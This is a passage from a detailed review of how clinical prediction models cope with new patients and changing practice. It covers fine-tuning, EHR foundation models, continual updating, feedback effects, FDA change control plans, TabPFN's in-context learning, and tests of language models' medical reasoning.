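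The study used 60% of the data for training, so it doesn't report how few local patients would have been enough. Four health systems fine-tuned version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model and Tufts used it without fine-tuning, but none of them ran both forms on the same patients, so their results don't show how much fine-tuning adds.

### Can developers prepare a model for change in advance?

Developers would not have to wait for new outcomes if they could train a model that stayed accurate when clinical practice changed. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) tested several ways of training such a model in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, using records of intensive care patients at the Boston hospital. They divided the records into four periods between 2008 and 2019 and predicted death, a long stay, sepsis and the need for a ventilator.

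The AUROC of a sepsis model trained on patients from 2008 to 2010 had fallen by 0.090 by 2017–2019. Among 100 new patients, 11 of whom would develop sepsis, the model would miss about one more case than it had originally.

Some of the methods compared the periods up to 2016 and looked for relationships that held in all of them. Others also used the characteristics of 100 to 1,500 patients from 2017 to 2019, without their outcomes, to train the network to represent old and new patients in similar ways. Neither approach produced more robust models than ordinary training on the same older records. Some versions did slightly better and others slightly worse, and using more of the new patients made no meaningful difference. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem of Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, which shows that new patients' characteristics are not enough, in general, to adapt a model.

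For sepsis, a model trained in the ordinary way on about 5,000 patients from the newest period made better predictions for that period than one trained on about 12,000 earlier patients. For death and ventilation, the newer data was not always better.

This study is four years old, but Subasri and colleagues took a similar view in 2025. They wrote that such methods show promise for medical images but have had limited effect on health records.

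### Models pretrained on millions of records

A hospital can also reduce the number of outcomes it needs by starting with a foundation model, which is trained on a very large body of general data and then adapted to many tasks. For health records, developers can arrange each patient's diagnoses, prescriptions and test results as a sequence of codes and train the model to predict the next day's codes from the earlier ones. This training requires no separate labels, so it can use every patient's record, including those of patients who never have the outcome the hospital wants to predict.

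The trained model then converts a patient's history into a list of several hundred numbers. A hospital can use these as predictors in a small model, such as a logistic regression, and fit only that model to its labelled patients.

In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) tested whether pretrained models lose accuracy more slowly over time. They used Stanford records, training on patients admitted from 2009 to 2012. On tasks where accuracy declined over the following five to nine years, AUROC fell by an average of 3% with the pretrained model and 7% with a regression based on counts of codes.

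In the 2024 study, Guo, Fries and colleagues moved a model pretrained on the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients to SickKids, where the median age was 7, and to the Boston hospital, where it was 56. They also tried continued pretraining, which trains the model further to predict the next day's codes in the new hospital's records. The table gives the average AUROC over eight outcomes.

| Model | SickKids | Boston |
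|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting trained on all local labels | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| Stanford model without continued pretraining | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| Stanford model with continued pretraining | 0.901 | 0.848 |

Only the gains with continued pretraining were statistically significant. All three rows use local outcomes, because even the unchanged Stanford model needed a local regression to convert its output into a risk estimate.

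With continued pretraining, 128 labelled patients, less than 1% of the training examples, were enough to match the average AUROC of gradient boosting trained on all the local labels. This is the strongest evidence here that a model can adapt to a new hospital with little data, but the sample was chosen so that 64 of the 128 patients had the outcome. At SickKids' death rate, a hospital would need about 11,000 admissions to find 64 deaths, which would take more than a year at 10,000 admissions a year. Finding 64 cases of low blood sodium would take over two and a half years.

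The results also differed widely between outcomes. Nearly half of the average gain at SickKids came from low blood sodium, which only 92 patients in the whole group had. For long stays, which were common, gradient boosting remained better at both hospitals. Pretraining seems to help most when a hospital has few labels and may add nothing when it has thousands.

Continued pretraining needs a lot of unlabelled data, although less than training a new foundation model. A model whose pretraining was continued on a tenth of the records at SickKids, or 40% of those in Boston, performed about as well as a foundation model trained from scratch on all the local records. A hospital would not have that many records in its first week with a new kind of patient.

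Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, applied the same Stanford model at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, without further pretraining. They used it to predict length of stay, fitting small local models to most of 81,371 admissions. They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in length of stay (on a logarithmic scale) that the predictions account for.

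The best model based on the Stanford numbers had an R² of 0.705, compared with 0.685 for the best model based on simple counts of codes. It did better than the count-based model in surgery but slightly worse in rehabilitation (0.33 against 0.36) and oncology (0.16 against 0.17). The overall figures are higher than those for any single department partly because departments differ so much in their usual length of stay. A basic model using only age, sex, department and recent admissions had an R² of about 0.5.

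The hospital's codes may explain some of the weakness. The researchers had to translate Italian records into the 26,249 codes that the Stanford model recognises. They could match 98% of diagnoses and 69% of laboratory measurements, but only 36% of drugs. Oncology records also lacked the stage of the cancer, which pretraining could not supply.

The model carried over useful information to Italy, and Nicora and colleagues conclude that it generalises there. But the gain over counting codes was small, even with tens of thousands of local labels. For patients with several admissions, whose longer histories should have suited the foundation model, counting codes did better (0.68 against 0.62). The best model had a median error of three days, and the researchers consider the errors too large for clinical use. They did not test the model with few local labels, the situation in which pretraining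 had helped most in Toronto and Boston.

### Updating a model continually

Subasri and colleagues also simulated continual learning on their Toronto data from March 2019 to August 2020. Each day, they ran a statistical test that compared patients from the last 14 days with earlier patients, without using outcomes, and they updated the model when the test detected a shift.

The test for dataset shift did not always detect changes one might expect it to. Two hospitals had switched to a more sensitive troponin test in 2015, a standard example of dataset shift, but the researchers detected none. They did detect shifts at another hospital when the number of tests for two other blood markers changed. After these shifts, AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. The researchers found no shift for the pandemic as a whole, but did find one in April 2020, during the first wave.

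Updates triggered by a detected shift worked better than updates at fixed intervals. The earlier version of the study also found that training data could be up to 60 days old without much loss of performance, which gives staff time to record outcomes. In that version, using more than about 180 days of past data made the updated model worse.

The 2025 paper reports that updating raised AUROC by 0.44 over a locked model during the pandemic. This figure is very probably a mistake. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the locked model would have had at most 0.56, close to guessing, and nothing else in the paper suggests it performed that badly. The other improvements in the paper are about 0.04 to 0.05, and the earlier version gives no number for this one. Updating plausibly helped, but the size of the gain is unknown. The researchers also seem to have chosen the update schedule using the same 18 months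 of data on which they measured its benefit, which would exaggerate the benefit a hospital could expect.

Updating can also make a model worse, because a neural network that trains for too long on recent patients may lose what it learned from earlier ones. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and Subasri and colleagues saw it when they increased the number of training passes. It would be especially harmful if the change were temporary and the earlier kinds of patients returned.

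An update can alter predictions for individual patients even when overall accuracy stays the same. Two versions of a model can each be right about 90% of patients and still disagree about as many as 20% of them. A doctor who sees a patient's predicted risk change may be unable to tell whether the change came from the patient's condition or the model update.

Feedback is a more serious danger, because a successful model changes the outcomes on which it is later trained. Suppose a model predicts a 40% risk of death for each of 100 patients and alerts staff to any risk above 30%. Staff respond with treatment that halves the risk, so 20 of the patients die instead of 40. If the hospital then retrains the model on these outcomes, the model will predict a 20% risk for such patients, and more data of this kind would only make that wrong estimate more precise. The next 100 patients will trigger no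 alert and receive no early treatment, and 40 of them will die.

Recalibration has the same weakness, because a model that helps prevent deaths will appear to predict too many. Feedback can also increase the number of recorded cases, as when a sepsis alert prompts the orders that the hospital uses to define sepsis.

A hospital can reduce the problem by recording which patients triggered an alert and what treatment followed, so that the update can account for both. This works only if some similar patients went without the alert or the treatment. Outcomes from a period when the model ran silently, such as the one at Tufts, avoid this problem, but they become outdated as practice changes.

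### What an American manufacturer may change

Subasri and colleagues, citing a 2021 article, write that regulation does not clearly define what may change in a clinical AI system after authorisation. The United States has since made its rules more specific. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to review a medical device again if the manufacturer changes it significantly. In December 2022, Congress allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without a new application.

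In its guidance for AI devices, finalized in December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The description should state whether updates will be automatic or manual, and whether they will be the same for every user or differ between sites. The changes should keep the device within its intended use.

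A plan could therefore allow a manufacturer to recalibrate a sepsis model for each hospital every six months, provided each new version passes a stated test. It would not ordinarily allow the manufacturer to offer a model authorised for adults for use in children. The rules apply only to software that the FDA regulates as a medical device.

Testing each version also lengthens the wait for data. A fair test of an update requires patients whose outcomes were not used to make it, so a hospital that wants 100 events for the update and 100 for the test needs 200. With 300 cases of sepsis a year, it would have them after eight months. With 57 deaths a year, as in the SickKids example, it would need three and a half years, and by then its patients and treatments might differ from those in the test data.

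## Can a model use a new dataset without being retrained?

Recalibration, refitting and fine-tuning change some of the numbers a model has learned. In-context learning keeps those numbers fixed and gives the model labelled examples along with the new patient's data. The main models that work this way on tables of measurements are prior-fitted networks, of which the best known is TabPFN, from Prior Labs.

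*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) calls the labelled patients the support set and the patients who need a prediction the query set. A prior-fitted network (PFN) uses the support set for every prediction, whereas a trained logistic regression uses only its weights. A hospital can therefore change a PFN's predictions by replacing the support set, without retraining the model.

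### Training on millions of invented tables

The parameters of a prior-fitted network come from synthetic data. Its developers write a program that generates random tables, and they call the range of tables it can produce the prior. According to *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the original TabPFN learned from tables that came partly from random cause-and-effect models and partly from random neural networks. Each round of training has four steps:

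1. The program draws a random rule for how the columns of a table depend on one another, and one column serves as the outcome.
2. It generates rows from that rule and divides them into a support set, which includes the outcomes, and query rows, which don't.
3. The network processes the support set and the query rows together and gives a probability for each missing outcome.
4. The computer compares these probabilities with the true outcomes, using the same −ln measure of error as a logistic regression, and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the error.

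The next round uses a new rule, and training continues for millions of tables. Memorising one table doesn't help with the next, so the error falls only as the network gets better at inferring a rule from the support set. The developers then fix the parameters. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that version 3 was pretrained only on synthetic data. The model's parameters therefore contain nothing about real patients or diseases.

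### From 300 patients to the 301st

Nguyen and colleagues give the formula that a prior-fitted network learns to approximate, which statisticians call the posterior predictive distribution:

p(y∣x, D) = ∫ p(y∣x, θ) p(θ∣D) dθ

D is the support set, x is the new patient's characteristics, y is her outcome, and θ is one rule that could have produced the data. The first factor is her risk if that rule is true, and the second is how plausible the rule is given the support set. The integral averages her risk over every rule in the prior, giving more weight to more plausible rules.

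Suppose a hospital has treated 300 patients with a new lung infection, of whom 60 died. The 301st patient has low blood oxygen. Assume the prior contains only two rules, which are equally likely before any data arrive. Under rule A, the risk of death is 30% with low oxygen and 10% without it. Under rule B, the risk is 20% for everyone.

| Support set | Deaths with low oxygen | Deaths with normal oxygen | Probability of rule A | Predicted risk for the new patient |
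|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patients | – | – | 50% | 25% |
| First 20 patients | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 66% | 27% |
| All 300 patients | 45 of 150 | 15 of 150 | Over 99.9% | 30% |

The 27% is 0.66 × 30% + 0.34 × 20%. All the model has learned about this infection is how many of the hospital's patients died and that deaths were more common among those with low oxygen. Pretraining supplied the two rules and their starting probabilities, which determine how much evidence the model needs to favour one rule over the other.

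TabPFN's prior covers a vast number of rules, including some with curved relationships and some in which certain columns have no effect. The network approximates the average over these rules in a single forward pass (one run of the data through its layers) instead of evaluating each one separately.

*TabPFN-3* describes what happens in that pass. The network summarises how each measurement varies in the support set, then condenses each patient's measurements into one list of numbers. It compares the support patients with one another and the new patient with all of them. From these comparisons it gives every support patient a weight w, and the weights add up to 1. The predicted risk is

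w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w₃₀₀y₃₀₀

where y is 1 for a patient who died and 0 for one who survived. If the 60 patients who died have 30% of the total weight, the 301st patient's risk is 30%. If she resembles no support patient more than any other, the weights are equal and her risk is the overall death rate of 20%. And if the hospital asks about strokes when none of the 300 patients had one, the predicted risk is practically zero.

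The prior can also be wrong. *Development and validation of an AI approach for hyperbilirubinemia assessment* points out that TabPFN relies on the assumption that real tables fall within its prior. In the two-rule example, if the true risk with low oxygen were 60%, the prediction could never rise above 30%, however many patients died. TabPFN's prior is much broader, but some problems are still hard for it. In *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) tested TabPFN version 2 on artificial problems with known probabilities and 6,667 support rows. In each problem, the support and query rows came from the same source. The average gap between the predicted and true probabilities was 2 percentage points on the easiest problems and 24 on the hardest, which had more noise, more irrelevant columns and more distorted patterns.

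### What the developers claim

The first version of TabPFN could handle only 1,000 rows of clean numerical data. Version 2, published in *Nature* in 2025, extended this to 10,000 rows and allowed categories, missing values and outliers. Version 2.5, from November 2025, has a limit of 100,000 rows and 2,000 columns. Version 3, from May 2026, can use a million rows if the table has no more than 200 columns. These limits are the largest table sizes for which the developers claim the best available performance.

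*TabPFN-3.5* (Jäger, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) describes the version of TabPFN released in September 2026. According to Prior Labs' *Changelog* (2026), a "Thinking" mode for better predictions on large datasets followed in November.

The developers say that version 2 was the first model of its kind to outperform tuned gradient-boosted trees on standard benchmarks. They say that version 3, in one forward pass, outperforms every other model on TabArena, a general benchmark for tabular data. Neither claim is specifically about clinical data, but *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) lists many medical uses, such as diagnosing stroke and predicting blood levels of the antibiotic vancomycin.

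Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026) note in *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* that TabPFN's developers reported a normalised AUROC 0.13 to 0.19 higher than that of its strongest rivals. Normalising usually sets the worst model's score on each dataset to 0 and the best model's to 1, so a large normalised gain can be a small gain in ordinary AUROC. If the models' ordinary AUROCs run from 0.80 to 0.84, a normalised gain of 0.15 is an ordinary gain of 0.006.

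### Does TabPFN do better on clinical data?

A hospital with 300 labelled patients can also fit a new logistic regression to their data in less than a second, so avoiding retraining is a minor convenience. TabPFN is more useful than older methods only if its pretraining lets it make better predictions from the same patients' data.

Shaktah and colleagues found little sign of this when they compared TabPFN 2.5 with 12 established models on 12 prediction tasks, most of them about cancer, with 788 to 139,528 patients each. TabPFN had a higher AUROC than the best of the 12 models in two tasks and a lower one in the other ten, but most of the differences were within 0.02. It also took a median of 5.5 times as long to run as the best rival. The comparison is slightly unfair to TabPFN, because the researchers used the same results to choose the strongest rival for each task. They also say they couldn't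 make full use of the largest datasets with TabPFN.

The paper also counts 21 earlier clinical comparisons. TabPFN did best in seven, established models did best in seven, and the result depended on the task in the other seven.

The amount of data may explain some of this disagreement. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares TabPFN-3 with two kinds of boosted trees, including XGBoost, on eight medical datasets. TabPFN-3 scored higher than XGBoost on a diabetes dataset (0.842 against 0.828) and a heart disease dataset (0.901 against 0.885), but lower on the large intensive care databases MIMIC (0.792 against 0.819) and eICU (0.759 against 0.792).

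TabPFN scores highest in many studies of single diseases, which often have few patients. In *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson’s disease using TabPFN*, TabPFN had an average AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.787 for a random forest (another method that combines decision trees) and 0.728 for logistic regression, but the sample was too small to establish which was best. *Interpretable machine learning for prediction of leptomeningeal metastasis in lung adenocarcinoma*, about the spread of lung cancer to the membranes around the brain, reports 0.842 for TabPFN, 0.833 for logistic regression and 0.798 for XGBoost. TabPFN's lead of 0.009 over logistic regression is unlikely to matter to a clinician.

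External validation can reverse the ranking of two models. *Screening for Cough Variant Asthma Using the TabPFN Model* tested TabPFN and XGBoost on three groups of patients with suspected cough variant asthma, a form of asthma whose main symptom is a cough.

| Test patients | AUROC, TabPFN | AUROC, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test group | 0.964 | 0.890 |
| Patients from a later period | 0.925 | 0.846 |
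| External group | 0.858 | 0.912 |

TabPFN's score fell by 0.106 from the internal group to the external group, while XGBoost's rose by 0.022. The reported percentages for the external group are consistent with only 78 patients, 35 of whom had the disease, and the confidence intervals overlap widely, so chance could explain the reversal. But a hospital that looked only at the internal results would have been too confident that TabPFN was the better choice.

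### How accurate are its probabilities?

Calibration is hard to measure in small studies because real patients' true risks are unknown. In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) therefore simulated patients whose true risks he had set. He registered his plan before the main simulation. In 48 scenarios, he gave TabPFN-3.5 and several other models data on between 200 and 3,000 patients, of whom 3%, 10% or 30% had the outcome. The main comparison was with a form of logistic regression designed to remain stable when few patients have the outcome.

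TabPFN's average error was equivalent to logistic regression's in 44 of 48 scenarios, within a margin of one percentage point (0.3 points when 3% of patients had the outcome). TabPFN was clearly better in the other four, which each had 200 patients, about six of them (3%) with the outcome.

With 200 patients and an outcome rate of 10%, the logistic regression predicted risks that were too extreme, which is typical of overfitting. TabPFN's predictions were more accurate, though sometimes not quite extreme enough. Pretraining should have this benefit, because it exposes the network to millions of small tables, many of which contain patterns that arose by chance.

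The advantage disappears as the number of patients grows. Even with 3,000 patients, TabPFN and logistic regression met Ebrahim's basic standard for calibration in only about a third to a half of samples when the outcome rate was 3%.

The 48 scenarios may have favoured logistic regression, since most of the simulated risks came from equations similar to its own. Ebrahim therefore also drew 1,000 scenarios at random, with more varied patterns and up to 30 predictors. He tested three prior-fitted networks, including TabPFN. Each was clearly better than logistic regression in 25% to 38% of these scenarios, mostly those with few patients and many predictors, and none was clearly worse in any. In Toronto and Boston, pretraining on health records also helped most when there were few labelled patients.

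### When the new patients differ from the support set

In pretraining, the support rows and query rows of each table come from the same rule and the same mix of cases, so the network learns to treat the support set as a fair sample of the cases it has to predict. A hospital's support set may not be a fair sample of the patients who need predictions.

In TabPFN-3, each query patient's prediction draws on the support patients but not on the other query patients, so a sudden change in the query patients doesn't alter the model's calculations. If a hospital asked about 500 patients with an unfamiliar illness, each patient's prediction would be the same as if the hospital had asked about that patient alone.

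Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of such changes on the accuracy of TabPFN version 2.5 in 14 datasets, not all of them medical. They took the support set from one group and tested the model on new cases from that group and on cases from another. These are four of the results:

| Dataset | Source of the support set | Other group | Accuracy, same group | Accuracy, other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
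| Heart disease | A clinic in Cleveland | An institute in Hungary | 82.4% | 66.8% |
| Cancer in tissue images | Three hospitals | Another hospital | 95.3% | 86.4% |
| Readmission with diabetes | Emergency admissions | Planned admissions | 88.6% | 90.9% |
| Type of forest | 2,000 to 2,500 metres | Above 3,000 metres | 90.4% | 6.9% |

In seven of the datasets, accuracy fell by more than about 5 percentage points, the most that chance could plausibly explain. In the other seven, it changed less or improved. The forest result is extreme, probably because the trees that dominate above 3,000 metres are uncommon lower down, so the support set contained few examples of them. A new disease could cause the same problem if the hospital's support set predated it.

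Staff don't notice the losses until outcomes are known, because the model still returns probabilities in the usual form. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose CALD, a method for detecting harmful changes without outcome data.

The table of losses covers only TabPFN, so the figures don't show that it is more fragile than other models. A model can also have high accuracy and still predict a rare outcome poorly.

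Ebrahim's tests on real patients compare TabPFN with logistic regression and measure calibration. In one test, the models learned from British stroke patients, 80% of whom had died or needed help with daily life six months later. They then predicted the same outcome for patients in other countries, where the rate was 55%. Both models' predictions were wrong by about 20 percentage points on average, and TabPFN-3.5's were slightly worse. TabPFN also did slightly worse in a test on sepsis patients, among whom the death rate rose from 4.9% to 19%.

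Recalibration with 500 local patients reduced the average error to about 2 points for stroke and 3 points for sepsis. With 100 patients it helped less, and in the simulations it usually made calibration worse. A hospital with 500 local patients whose outcomes are known could instead use them as TabPFN's support set, alone or with the earlier patients. Including the earlier patients would give the model more data but make the data less relevant on average, a trade-off that Ben-David and colleagues analysed.

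### Can developers build resistance to change into the prior?

One way to address this problem is to train the model on synthetic tables whose underlying rules shift gradually over time. Drift-Resilient TabPFN was trained this way to help it account for differences between the support set and later patients.

Nguyen and colleagues tested Drift-Resilient TabPFN on the same datasets, plus a second version of the tissue images. On average, it was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than standard TabPFN on the changed groups, and 2.2 points less accurate on those where the change had been harmful. It improved accuracy on two of the eight harmful changes, the forests (by 3.8 points) and the second version of the tissue images (by 3.0), but all eight were still harmful.

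The test wasn't a fair trial of the model's intended use. The largest losses, of 5 to 8 points, were on three collections of ordinary images, where the change was, for instance, from photographs to drawings, which is unlike a gradual change over time. Drift-Resilient TabPFN might do better at a hospital whose patients age slowly or whose treatments improve year by year. But developers have to choose in advance which changes to simulate, and a hospital needs outcome data to tell whether it faces one of them.

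Prior Labs also offers versions of TabPFN-3 for out-of-distribution data. Prior Labs' *Add v3 OOD checkpoints + README rows* shows that these versions have the same parameters as the standard ones and differ only in how they prepare the input data. Better scaling may keep an extreme laboratory value from distorting a prediction, but it can't detect that the value now carries a different risk.

### A new disease, but not without outcomes

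TabPFN's developers trained version 3 on no patient data, yet it can estimate the risk of death from an infection that didn't exist when they fixed its parameters. This is a counterexample to the claim that a model can only reproduce the patterns of the patients it was trained on. The junior doctor in Singapore who said a system couldn't learn from a new and sudden dataset was wrong about this kind of model.

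However, the claim is almost literally true of the support set, because every risk that TabPFN-3 calculates is a weighted average of outcomes the hospital has supplied. In its first week with a new disease, the hospital has no outcomes for that disease. It could use patients with older infections as the support set, but the prediction would then assume that the new infection behaves like the old ones. The same problem arises with the tourist from South India if the hospital has no outcomes for patients with similar bacteria. Adding her outcome to the support set afterwards would give the model one more example, but only for predictions about later patients.

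Pretraining may shorten the wait for enough outcomes to adapt a model. Ebrahim found the clearest benefit with about six cases of the outcome, far fewer than the 100 a hospital would want for reliable recalibration. But in one of those scenarios, where the average risk was only 3%, TabPFN's predictions were still wrong by more than one percentage point on average.

A new support set can change every patient's predicted risk, so hospitals also need to do the same testing that retraining would require. The feedback problem remains, because patients whom an alert helped to save would join the support set as survivors.

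## Do language models reason through unfamiliar cases or match them to familiar ones?

A doctor can describe a new disease to a large language model in words, whereas TabPFN can learn about it only from patients whose outcomes are known. Language models learn by predicting the next word in enormous collections of text, including medical textbooks, journal articles and case reports, so they have general medical knowledge that no hospital's dataset contains. If a doctor writes that a new treatment halves the risk of death, a language model could in principle lower its risk estimate before any local outcomes are known. Its training text might also include which antibiotics often fail in South India, in which case it could warn that the Singapore system's recommendation may not work for the tourist.

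A language model may diagnose a puzzling case correctly because it worked through the findings, or because its training text included that case or a very similar one. It is hard to know which, because developers seldom publish the full training text, whereas a hospital can find out which patients its sepsis model learned from. Researchers have tried to test which explanation is right by altering well-known exam questions, writing new ones and using unpublished cases.

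### Removing the right answer

For *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of multiple-choice medical questions, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the altered questions, and the researchers kept the 68 for which the new option was correct. Six models answered the original and altered versions in March and April 2025, with a prompt that told them to write out their reasoning first.

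| Model | Correct, original | Correct, altered | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 | 57 of 68 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 | 54 of 68 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 of 68 | 42 of 68 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 of 68 | 40 of 68 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58 of 68 | 33 of 68 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 of 68 | 29 of 68 | 38.2 |

The article's text and table assign the drops differently among Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, but only the table gives the number of correct answers used to calculate each drop.

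Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions, because both require the same clinical reasoning. But the altered question is harder. In their example, the correct answer to the original question was reassurance. Someone who thinks reassurance is slightly better than a blood test gets the original right, but may choose the blood test once reassurance is gone. To get the altered version right, they have to be confident that every remaining option is wrong. Bedi and colleagues didn't give the altered questions to doctors, so we can't tell from their study how much of the drop comes from this extra difficulty.

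Difficulty is unlikely to explain all of the drop in scores. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered the same number of original questions correctly, but DeepSeek-R1's total fell by six and Gemini's by 23. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length before answering, had the smallest drops. Some of the others may have avoided "None of the other answers" because it was rarely correct in the exam questions they had read. That would be a kind of pattern matching, but it would mainly be evidence of what they know about exams rather than medicine.

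A correct answer to an altered question is also ambiguous, because a model that had memorised "reassurance" could choose the new option only because "reassurance" was missing from the list, without using any information about the patient.

Bedi and colleagues conclude that a system whose accuracy falls from 80% to 42% would be unreliable in clinics, where novel presentations are common. However, the altered questions describe the same patients as the originals. The test shows that some models' exam scores depended heavily on the answer options, which is a good reason to distrust those scores, but it doesn't measure how the models handle a new kind of patient.

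### Questions that punish habit

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a set of 100 new questions designed to provoke the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar method stops someone from seeing a better one. In one question, a patient takes an anticoagulant, which in medical texts often leads to a brain bleed, but this patient has no brain, so a brain bleed is impossible. In other questions, a laboratory value is close to a familiar cutoff that doesn't apply to that patient. About half of the questions include the option of seeking more information.

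Five physicians averaged 66% on the questions. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. Several others did no better than guessing. The questions have no unaltered versions, so the study can't measure how much each model's score dropped. It can only compare the best models with the physicians, who scored 14 to 18 percentage points higher.

Some mistakes were strange. One question involved a blood pressure measurement in an amputated limb, and o1 proposed measuring it on the patient's forehead with a special cuff that doesn't exist. The models were also overconfident. The researchers asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and the models gave consistent answers far more often than their accuracy justified.

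The difficulty of the questions alone doesn't seem to explain DeepSeek-R1's errors. Most of the physicians were wrong on 20 of the 100 questions, and their accuracy was 36% on those 20 and 73% on the other 80. DeepSeek-R1 scored 51% on the 20, which implies about 52% on the rest. Sorting questions by the physicians' own errors exaggerates the gap in the physicians' accuracy, but the model did about as well on the questions they found hard as on the others, so its errors seem to have had different causes from theirs.

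The low scores are partly due to the design, since Kim and colleagues wrote the questions to exploit a suspected weakness of language models. They acknowledge that doctors are unlikely to meet such cases and that nobody has yet confirmed that the questions measure the Einstellung effect. They also suggest that inflexible models could weaken preparedness for a new pathogen like the virus that causes COVID-19. This concern is reasonable, but the test may not show how models would handle a new disease, because it poses unusual reasoning problems about familiar medicine, and a new disease might have an ordinary pattern of symptoms.

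*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) reports that models failed repeatedly at four kinds of clinical inference even when they had the relevant knowledge. It attributes this to the models' architecture and concludes that making them larger will not be enough. Test scores alone can't establish that. The drops in Bedi and colleagues' study ranged from 8.8 to 38.2 points among models with broadly similar architectures, so training probably matters a great deal. In *Critique of impure reason*, Sim and Chen (2025) note that surprisingly few studies examine how medical language models reach their answers, rather than how often they are right.

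The models in the altered-question test and mARC-QA all date from early 2025 or earlier, so their scores are not evidence about the models of 2026.

*Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026), by some of the researchers behind mARC-QA, tested newer models on a different kind of question. Six models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each wrote 50 difficult questions in the style of specialist medical exams. All six then answered the full set of 300 and scored between 86% and 92%. The researchers searched public question sets for runs of ten words shared with the new questions and found no exact or near-duplicate matches. On a sample of 90 questions, physicians scored 86% and the models together scored 94%, a difference that could be due to chance.

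This comparison favours the models in two ways. A question entered the exam only if at least four of the same six models accepted it and its answer, so the exam left out any question whose answer most of them wrongly rejected. The researchers also marked the models' joint answer as correct even if only three of the six were right. The exam shows that recent models do well on new wording, but its questions came from what models already knew and were not designed so that a familiar response would be wrong.

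### Difficult cases and the problem of overlap

The best evidence for language models comes from diagnosis. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 models with physicians in several experiments. The largest used 143 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2021 and September 2024. The early version, o1-preview, included the correct diagnosis in its suggestions in 78% of the cases and put it first in 52%. On a subset of 101 cases, it did better than an earlier group of physicians.

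These cases are public, so the model's training data might have included them and their solutions. An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), gives the training cutoff as October 2023, so the researchers compared cases from before and after that date. The model's suggestions included the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the older cases and 73.5% of the newer ones, and the researchers found no evidence of a significant difference.

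That result is less reassuring than it seems. The percentages imply 109 older cases and only 34 newer ones, so the 6-point difference has a margin of error of about 17 points. The data are compatible with no memorisation, but also with accuracy falling by more than 20 points on cases the model could not have read. Even with a fall that large, the model would have been right in more than half of the new cases.

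A safer test used six cases that researchers have never released, to keep computer systems from learning them. The median score was 97% for o1-preview and 74% for physicians using ordinary reference sources. The estimated difference was 20 points, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.4 to 41.

The largest gap in the paper was on five cases about how to manage a patient, where o1-preview's median score was 89% and physicians using ordinary sources scored 34%. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd objects that this gap cannot be cleanly attributed to the model's superiority. Graders awarded points from a list of expected items, which can favor a long, thorough answer over a brief one from a doctor who would have managed the patient correctly.

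The experiment closest to clinical practice used 76 randomly selected emergency patients at the Boston hospital. The o1 model and two attending physicians each suggested diagnoses from the written record at three stages. Two other physicians judged whether each list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it. They almost never knew whether a list came from a person or a model.

| Stage | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
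|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's training text probably didn't include these cases, because they came from hospital records and not from published reports. In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said his main conclusion was that the model works with the messy data of a real emergency department. The physicians in the comparison also had only the records and could not see the patients. Because the researchers chose patients at random, most of them probably did not have especially unusual illnesses. The result is therefore good evidence that a language model can diagnose new patients, but weaker evidence that it can diagnose patients unlike those in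 its training text.

The journal cases are more unusual, but medical texts may still describe a rare disease. If they do, the case may only require matching a confusing set of symptoms to that description, as physicians also do. The distinction between reasoning and matching matters more when a disease is too new to have been described, or when one fact makes the obvious match wrong, as in mARC-QA.

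Rao and colleagues at Mass General Brigham reached a less favourable conclusion after testing 21 language models in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, the models received 29 standard cases in stages, and medical students scored each answer against the MSD Manual, a medical reference. Technology Networks reports that every model found the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the relevant information, but that all did poorly at listing possible diagnoses early in a case.

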